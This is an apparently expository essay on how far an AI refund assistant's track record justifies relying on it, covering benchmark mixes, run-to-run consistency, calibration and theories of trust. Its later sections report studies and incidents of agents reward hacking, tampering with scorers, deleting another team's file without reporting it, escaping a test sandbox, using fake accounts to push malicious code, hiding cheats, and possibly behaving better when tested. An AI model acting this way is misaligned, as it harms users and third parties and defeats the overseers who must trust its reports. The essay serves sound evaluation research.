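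A track record can stop being valid even if the assistant is never updated, because the tasks can change. If a celebrity announces a rare illness, for example, many more people may ask their doctors about it, and a diagnostic model trained on earlier patients may do worse with the new ones.

An update can also do harm even if it makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose refund requests come in 100 equally common kinds. The old version gets 95 right, and the owner has learned to check the other five, so no errors get through. The new version gets 98 right, but the two it gets wrong are among the 95 that the owner doesn't check, so 2% of refunds now go out wrong.

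In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring this with a compatibility score, the share of tasks the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 93 out of 95, or about 98%. According to Hatherley, they found that updates can sharply reduce the joint performance of people and AI systems, because people rely on what they learned about the old version. Performance recovers as people get used to the new one.

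Hatherley considers giving users "update cards" that describe what has changed, but doubts that such general information would help much with particular decisions. The owner could get more specific evidence by keeping a file of old requests with the correct refunds and running each new version on them before it handles real money. This would measure compatibility on the shop's own refunds, but only for the kinds of request in the file.

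### Benchmarks and other people's experience

Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, offer far more cases than one shop can, but a benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a refund benchmark are ordinary and half are unusual. Assistant A gets 90% of both kinds right, so it scores 90%. Assistant B gets 99% of the ordinary tasks and 79% of the unusual ones right, so it scores 89%. But in a shop where 95% of refunds are ordinary, B would be right 98% of the time and A only 90%. The shop's owner can work this out only if the benchmark's publisher reports results for each kind of task.

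Pan and colleagues report that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. An agent can seem better overall when it is only better suited to the tasks in the sample. They also cite Tan and colleagues, who found in experiments that an agent's reliability depends on the software around it as well as on the model. The score a developer reports for an agent may therefore not hold in a shop that uses a different payment tool.

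The benchmark also has to count the same things as successes as the shop does. Durán observes that once programmers build a concept into a system, the system applies it everywhere, even where people understand it differently. His example is "health", which one program might define by normal body measurements, while a community that considers blood transfusions harmful would count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. Similarly, a benchmark that rewards quick refunds would favour an assistant that is too generous for a shop with a strict policy.

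Another user's experience can mislead in the same way. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that software for identifying gender from photos of faces was correct about 99% of the time for white men but 65.3% of the time for the group with the worst results. A white man who recommended it could have been right about his own experience. Two copies of one product can also differ. Hatherley describes a diagnostic system that two hospitals update separately with their own data, so a doctor who enters the same symptoms at both gets different diagnoses.

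Another shop's successes are good evidence if it uses the same version of the assistant with similar instructions and has a similar policy and similar customers. Its failures can be useful even when fewer of these conditions hold. If a shop abroad reports that the assistant paid a yen refund twice, the owner doesn't learn how often this would happen in their own shop, but does know to test for it.

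### How instability undermines a record

An assistant's record can still be useful when its results change with small differences in the request, because sometimes this instability only lowers the success rate. If an assistant converts yen correctly on some runs and not on others, a long enough record of yen refunds will include the mistakes, and the owner can decide whether the success rate is good enough.

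Instability can also leave the owner unable to tell which failure rate applies. Two assistants might each get 1% of a shop's refunds wrong. One fails at random, so every refund has a 1% chance of going wrong. The other always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the total, and never on any other, so its chance of failure on any particular refund is either 0 or 100%. Their overall records would look much the same.

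According to the argument from instability, the owner is justified in applying a success rate to the next refund only if they have good reason to think it is similar in relevant ways to the refunds the rate is based on. The owner may have no such reason if differences they can't recognise have a large effect on success. Without such a reason, even an excellent record doesn't justify relying on the assistant.

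Instability alone doesn't establish this. If the mix of requests stays the same, the patchy assistant will still fail on about 1% of them. An owner who can't tell the kinds apart can sensibly use 1% as the chance of failure on the next request, much as an insurer can use an average without knowing which houses will burn down. The argument works when the mix has changed, or when the owner can see that a request is unusual but has little evidence about others like it, as with the partial refund in yen.

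A success rate that is too low is a problem on any theory of justification. Not knowing which rate applies isn't a problem on Goldman's theory, but it matters to an owner who needs reasons for handing over a task. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* also considers a stricter condition, safety, which requires roughly that a belief couldn't easily have been false. An output that would have been wrong if the email had been worded slightly differently might fail this condition even if the algorithm is very accurate overall. But the owner needs to know only that the risk of a wrong refund is acceptable, not that a particular refund will be right.

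Human skills go together in familiar ways, so a clerk who can work out a partial refund in yen can almost certainly handle an email that mentions two prices. The owner could therefore give a clerk's ordinary refunds considerable weight when judging how the clerk would handle unusual ones. With an AI assistant, the owner has much less basis for deciding how much weight ordinary refunds should get.

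Hatherley considers the objection that worrying more about changes in AI systems than about changes in human experts, who also revise their views, is a double standard. Hatherley replies that experts can explain why their answer has changed, that small changes affect them less drastically, and that each expert influences fewer decisions. The point about explanations is less persuasive for language models, which can also explain a changed answer, though the explanation may be false. The point about small changes is stronger, but how far it applies to a given assistant has to be measured.

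Comparing an assistant with a person also requires a reference class. Hatherley points out that a diagnostic system might be more reliable than doctors across the population but less reliable for a local community or for patients with a particular disease. Similarly, the assistant might be better than the clerk at full refunds in dollars but worse at partial refunds in yen.

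## How much assistants vary between runs, wordings and tasks

The shop's record contains one attempt at each of 200 refunds. It can't show whether the assistant would have paid the same amount if it had handled the same email again, or if the customer had worded the email differently. Researchers can test this by running an assistant many times on the same simulated tasks.

### What an average hides

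Suppose two assistants each complete 90% of their tasks. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, so its chance of getting a task right eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The steady one always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so it gets 90% of tasks right eight times in a row.

When researchers repeat a task, they often report two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With eight attempts, the erratic assistant scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8, while the steady one scores 90% on both.

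This difference affects what the owner can do about the errors. If the steady assistant always fails on partial refunds, the owner can find this out with a few tests and handle those refunds personally. Setting aside one type of refund wouldn't help with the erratic assistant, but the owner could have it work out each refund twice before paying and check the cases where the two amounts differ. Exactly one of the amounts would be wrong for 18% of refunds, and both for only 1%. Running the steady assistant twice wouldn't help, because it would repeat its mistakes.

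### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

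They ran every task five times. Where they could, they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. The results still varied. For example, a busy server may group requests differently each time, which slightly changes how the computer rounds its numbers. A tiny rounding difference can lead the model to choose a different word and then a different action.

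Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions, which they found in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how far an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with new wordings, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded.
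- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

### Consistency

The main measure of consistency compares outcomes. If T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. If approval is correct, the success rate p_t is 0.6 and the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. A task with four successes out of five scores 0.36, and one with five out of five scores 1.

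An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. Readers therefore need to consider the measure alongside the success rate. For example, an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five at every task has a success rate of 80% and a consistency of 0.36. An agent that always succeeds at four tasks out of five and always fails at the fifth has the same success rate but a consistency of 1.

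Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents mostly chose the same types of action each time but performed them in different orders. They also used very different amounts of computation on the same task, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. This is plausible, but part of the explanation may be that a weak model fails the same hard tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency.

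### New wordings and broken tools

To test robustness to wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but no loss of information. One rewritten question was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The robustness score is the success rate on the new wordings divided by the rate on the original, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives a score of 0.9.

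Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer service agent has only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while an agent searching the open web can start in the wrong direction and go further astray with each step. If they are right, this is good news for the shop's owner, because handling refunds is much more like τ-bench than GAIA.

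Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but the result for failing tools is less impressive than it looks. The test software was set to disrupt 20% of calls, but the code outlined in the paper's appendix retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive attempts. About one disrupted call in ten would still fail, so the agent would receive an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

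### Confidence and rule-breaking

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They distinguish calibration (whether tasks rated 80 succeed about 80% of the time) from discrimination (whether the agent rates its successes higher than its failures).

An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and rates every one at 70% has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which reflects both. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that rates every task at 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that rates its successes at 95% and its failures at 30% scores 0.97, and is much more useful to an owner who has to choose which refunds to check.

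Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, although the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, but most models' confidence ratings still identified failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination barely improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. So an assistant can estimate its overall success rate fairly well without being able to identify which tasks it got wrong.

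To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each τ-bench conversation and look for broken rules. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were mild. The most common violation across all models was handling money incorrectly, such as refunding more than the customer paid. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

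They conclude that 24 months of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with more progress on τ-bench than on GAIA. They used 26 τ-bench tasks, so one task changes a score by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. They also used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and they used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge whether rules were broken. The three companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

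### Easy questions, sixteen times

Language models can do hard things and fail at easy ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier". In their 2023 experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 did better than those without it on tasks inside the boundary but were more often wrong on a task outside it, though the tasks seemed similarly difficult.

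The boundary has moved a long way since then. To find what remains of it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, all newer than those in the Rabanser study, on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or the layout.

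The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure.

The table compares some of these scores with the single-try rate raised to the 16th power, which is what they would be if a model's errors fell at random.

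| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The actual scores are much higher than the random ones because each model's errors are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady assistant. It got a question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time, almost the same as its single-try rate. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

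It is hard to guess which questions a model will fail. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on all six runs. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 runs, and the other three questions in 11 of 324. An owner who had tested the original question would have had no warning. Asking a second company's model to check the answer might not have helped either, because most of the models shared the weakness.

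Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions in images or miscounted objects. In 40% of the cases the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A refund assistant with a perfect record on written requests could still pay for five broken glasses when the customer's photo shows four.

Models also tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. This supports the suspicion that an owner can't predict an assistant's weak spots by asking what would confuse a clerk.

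But the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, which is below the best models' single-try rate. If human errors were random, a person would get 16 such questions right in a row only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people repeatedly, so their actual consistency is unknown.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. They also counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, and its score for 16 correct answers would have been 67.4% if refusals hadn't counted against it. A shop would rather have an assistant refer a case to the owner than pay the wrong amount, so for this purpose the score is a little too low.

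An assistant's performance also depends on its settings. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score for 16 correct answers on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell by only about three points. An owner who switches to a cheaper reasoning setting has in effect changed the assistant, even though the model's name stays the same.

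### Longer tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relates an agent's success to the length of a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. These lengths measure how difficult the tasks are, and an agent often needs much less time than the expert.

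The two horizons are far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5. In February 2026, METR estimated them at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

An assistant with a 50% success rate may succeed at the same half of its tasks every time, or its results may vary between runs of the same task. GPT-5 showed a mix of the two on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

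A horizon of many hours doesn't show that an agent can safely give refunds, even though a refund takes a clerk only a few minutes. The owner wants a success rate of at least 99%, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. We can estimate one by extending the curve that METR fits to its results. On this curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon and b depends on the agent. GPT-5's odds are 4 to 1 at 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.81. The odds then reach 99 to 1 only for tasks of about half a minute.

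The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about nine seconds. The newer and more capable model is unlikely to be worse at short tasks, so the curve probably isn't accurate that far from the data. Nobody can infer from a 14-hour horizon how often an agent will get a five-minute task wrong.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3 but hardly change their rate of growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

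By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tests, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A good record on refunds with a clear right answer may therefore be weak evidence of how an assistant will handle disputes, where it has to judge whether a customer's excuse is reasonable.

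### Guessing

An assistant that sometimes fails is easier to rely on if it stops when it can't work out what to do. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures something similar with factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered.

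The leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give a correct one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists this rate as 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, at a high one. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting must be over 50%, judging by its other results. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) is 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

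Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on about one question in eight, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. But a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions. An owner who can easily deal with unanswered cases might prefer that model, even though it knows less.

Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained models were more accurate than earlier ones, but also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where the earlier ones had avoided the question. A year later, Artificial Analysis launched its own test and reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Some leading models now rarely guess, so making models more capable doesn't inevitably make them guess more.

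The test uses questions that models answer from memory, whereas a refund assistant can look up the order. The rates therefore don't show how often the assistant would invent an amount when the order is missing. The owner could find out by sending it requests with order numbers that don't exist.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving models would eliminate all this variation only if they reached perfect accuracy, and that models are far from it on realistic tasks. They add that two models with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are easy to identify.

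Their answer understates how much high accuracy limits inconsistency. Under their formula, an agent that succeeds on a fraction a of its runs must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. The minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it is 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. A very accurate agent therefore can't be very inconsistent, so the developer's reply is reasonable well before models become perfect.

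The newer results support this. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try rate on Kelly and colleagues' exam rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the rate for 16 correct answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. METR found that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher reliability levels, which it hasn't measured.

However, the formula does not guarantee that an agent can recognise its own failures. Some of the newest models in the Rabanser study were worse at this on GAIA than their predecessors. The guessing rates also differ too much among the leading models for capability alone to explain the differences.

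The reply also depends on the tasks staying the same. As models improve, owners are likely to give them harder tasks, on which errors are more common.

The owner can measure how much the current assistant varies by having it handle 40 old requests five times each in a copy of the shop's systems, with slightly different wording each time. If the same request produces two different refund amounts, there is a problem, even if the owner hasn't worked out the right amount. If all 200 runs are correct, the owner should still count only 40 successes, because a consistent assistant would repeat its result for each request. Those 40 successes put the upper bound on its failure probability at about 7%.

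## Whether past success shows that an assistant will do what was asked

A refund assistant that can follow the shop's policy may not do so. According to Habgood-Coote, knowing how to do a task isn't enough to make a helper a "fully trustworthy collaborator". The helper must also commit to the task, put in enough effort and follow through. He suggests judging commitment by whether the helper intends to do the task.

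The owner can ask a new clerk whether they intend to follow the policy, and usually has some reason to believe the answer. An assistant will also reply that it intends to, but it might give the same reply whether or not it later does, so the owner has to look for evidence in what the assistant has done.

Suppose the shop pays a refund only after the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. The payment service won't send the money until the assistant ticks a box marked "item received", but the assistant is able to tick it early. If a customer writes that the parcel is in the post, the assistant's instructions require it to wait. If it ticks the box anyway and the parcel arrives two days later, the refund will look like any other success.

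### Goodwill and commitment

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that when we trust people, we depend on their goodwill, not only their ability. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, discusses her example of Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg could rely on it in their own routines. But they didn't trust him to walk, because he wasn't doing it for them.

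Kant's daily walks gave his neighbours an excellent track record to rely on. But he walked for his own reasons, and if those had changed, he might have stopped, even if that inconvenienced them. An assistant's good record could be similar. It may have acted only after parcels arrived because its training favours following the policy, or just because the parcels happened to have arrived already.

In 2014, Hawley proposed that you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet that commitment. This account suits a shop better than Baier's, because a clerk who has agreed to apply the returns policy doesn't have to like the owner. It also explains why a lack of trust isn't always distrust. Drawing on Hawley, Durán and Pozzi point out that you neither trust nor distrust your doctor to repair your car. Distrust is a moral criticism, and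 it would be unfair to criticise the doctor for failing at a job that isn't theirs.

Both accounts give the owner a reason to expect a clerk to behave well in new situations. A clerk who means well, or who takes the job's commitments seriously, has a reason to wait for the parcel even if nobody would find out if they didn't.

### Trusting a machine

A program probably can't have goodwill, or make a commitment and answer for breaking it. Many philosophers therefore say that we can only rely on AI systems, not trust them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, accepts this and argues that it creates a problem for science. Researchers in a large team often can't check each other's work, so they have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and can hold them responsible if they aren't. They can also use instruments they don't understand,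 if someone trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility for them. But nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results.

Koskinen considers three responses. Scientists could settle for evidence that the system is reliable, but this leaves out the responsibility that makes trust between colleagues possible. They could treat the system as a kind of colleague, but it can't answer for its work. Or they could treat the researcher and the system as a single extended agent, but the researcher has to take responsibility for a part they can't see into. Koskinen finds that all three conflict with the usual view of how trust works in science.

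The shop's problem is milder because the owner can compare any refund with the warehouse's records, and customers know whom to hold responsible if their money doesn't arrive. But the owner still can't expect the assistant to be ashamed of ticking the box early, or to fear losing its job.

Other philosophers think that some kinds of trust do suit machines. Viehoff describes three such accounts. For Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without questioning whether it will work, as a climber trusts a rope. Ferrario and colleagues say that we trust a system if we rely on it and plan to keep doing so without gathering more information about it. Nickel thinks that we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to serve its purpose, and that we blame its designers if it fails.

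According to Nguyen, an owner who has stopped thinking about whether refunds go out correctly already trusts the assistant. This describes the owner's attitude but doesn't tell us whether it is sensible. Viehoff argues that the choice between concepts of trust wouldn't matter much if everyone understood which one they were using. In practice people don't, and he warns that reserving trust for agents also makes it harder to say that we distrust a machine. The owner can avoid the dispute by saying, "I won't rely on it to wait for the parcel."

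### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that justified trust in an assistant requires both competence and alignment. A competent assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do, and an aligned one acts in keeping with the user's values and interests. These criteria are useful even to someone who only wants to rely on an assistant.

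Manzini and colleagues apply both conditions to the developer as well. A developer needs the skill to build an assistant that works and serves its users, and the motives and commitments to do so. They imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. The user could have a spotless record of successful bookings and still be paying too much.

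Something similar could happen at the shop if the developer charges a fee for each request the assistant closes. The developer would then earn more when the assistant pays a doubtful refund than when it refers the case to the owner. The owner can spot such incentives more easily in the contract than in the record. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight.

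A record can provide evidence of alignment only through cases where an aligned assistant and a misaligned one would act differently. Suppose that in 192 of the shop's 200 refunds, the parcel had arrived before the assistant opened the request. Honest and dishonest assistants would both tick the box in those cases, so the owner can't use them to tell which kind the shop has.

The other eight cases do help, if the owner compares the time of each tick with the time of the warehouse's scan. An owner might start out thinking it equally likely that the assistant always waits for the scan and that it ticks early half the time. If it waited in all eight cases, the odds are now 256 to 1 that it always waits, because an assistant that ticks early half the time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of waiting in all eight. But an assistant that ticks early only one time in ten would wait in all eight cases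 about 43% of the time. If that were the alternative, the owner's confidence that the assistant always waits should rise only from 50% to about 70%.

### How often agents cheat

Researchers call shortcuts like this reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

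Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates varied enormously:

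| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. None of this could explain a gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8%.

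Yet a shop might not notice that gap. If the rates carried over to refunds, an assistant at the bottom of the table would tick the box early in about five of the eight cases where the parcel was late, and one at the top would almost never do so. If all the parcels eventually arrived, each would still have a record of 200 refunds with no known error.

A shortcut can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

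Competence is a poor guide to whether an agent will cheat. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat, and the researchers thought the cause was how developers had trained the models. So an assistant's skill with difficult refunds doesn't show an owner that it will wait for the parcel.

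A track record is even less informative when agents hide what they have done, because the owner notices a smaller share of the failures. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception.

In everyday use, assistants may overstep their instructions more often than they cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how often these behaviours occur. But they suggest that an owner should also look for actions nobody asked for, like Operator's purchase of the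 eggs, because a test for cheating might miss them.

### Learning from an accepted cheat

An assistant's tendency to cheat can change even if the model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

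Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file of their earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of the agents cheated. When it included an accepted submission in which a teammate had cheated, 94% did.

Adding one sentence to the instructions also made cheating much more common. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, although they had no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 out of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated.

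Vaid considers two explanations. The agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it how to pass. There is evidence for both. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 59 of 172 agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

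The effect could also carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference.

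These experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which model does better may depend on the setting.

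Many shops would let a refund assistant consult past cases. Suppose a clerk once ticked "item received" early as a favour to a regular customer, and the system marked the refund as approved. If the assistant handled its 200 refunds before that case entered the file, those refunds may be poor evidence of what it will do now. Vaid's results also suggest that the owner would do better to remove the case than to mark it as a mistake, since many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected.

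### Conduct under observation

So far, the owner has checked every refund before the money went out. If the assistant behaves differently when nobody checks, those 200 refunds don't show how it will handle an unchecked one.

Training could produce this behaviour without the model having anything like a guilty conscience. Developers reward behaviour that their graders approve of. One model might learn to always wait for the parcel, and another to wait only when something in the text suggests that a grader will look. If the graders looked at every case with such a hint and at no others, both models would earn the same rewards, so training would not favour the model that always waits.

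An assistant at work can also receive hints of this kind. It might use a tool called "submit refund for approval" while the owner is checking its work, and that tool might become "send refund" once the owner stops. The owner could then be relying on the assistant in conditions it has never worked in.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell good conduct from conduct that depends on being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the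 model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

At that rate, someone who watched only three runs would have seen nothing wrong about half the time. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training, in which case the good behaviour should carry over to real work at least to some extent. But it may not carry over if the models behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

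Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. That possibility doesn't show that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test, after all, and an agent that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise might even take more risks than it otherwise would. But until someone has compared an assistant's behaviour with and without signs of observation, its record under observation is weaker evidence than a record of that length would otherwise be.

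### Harmless because of its limits

An assistant can also have a clean record because it was unable to do anything worse. The same *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in Anthropic's models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. But it also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

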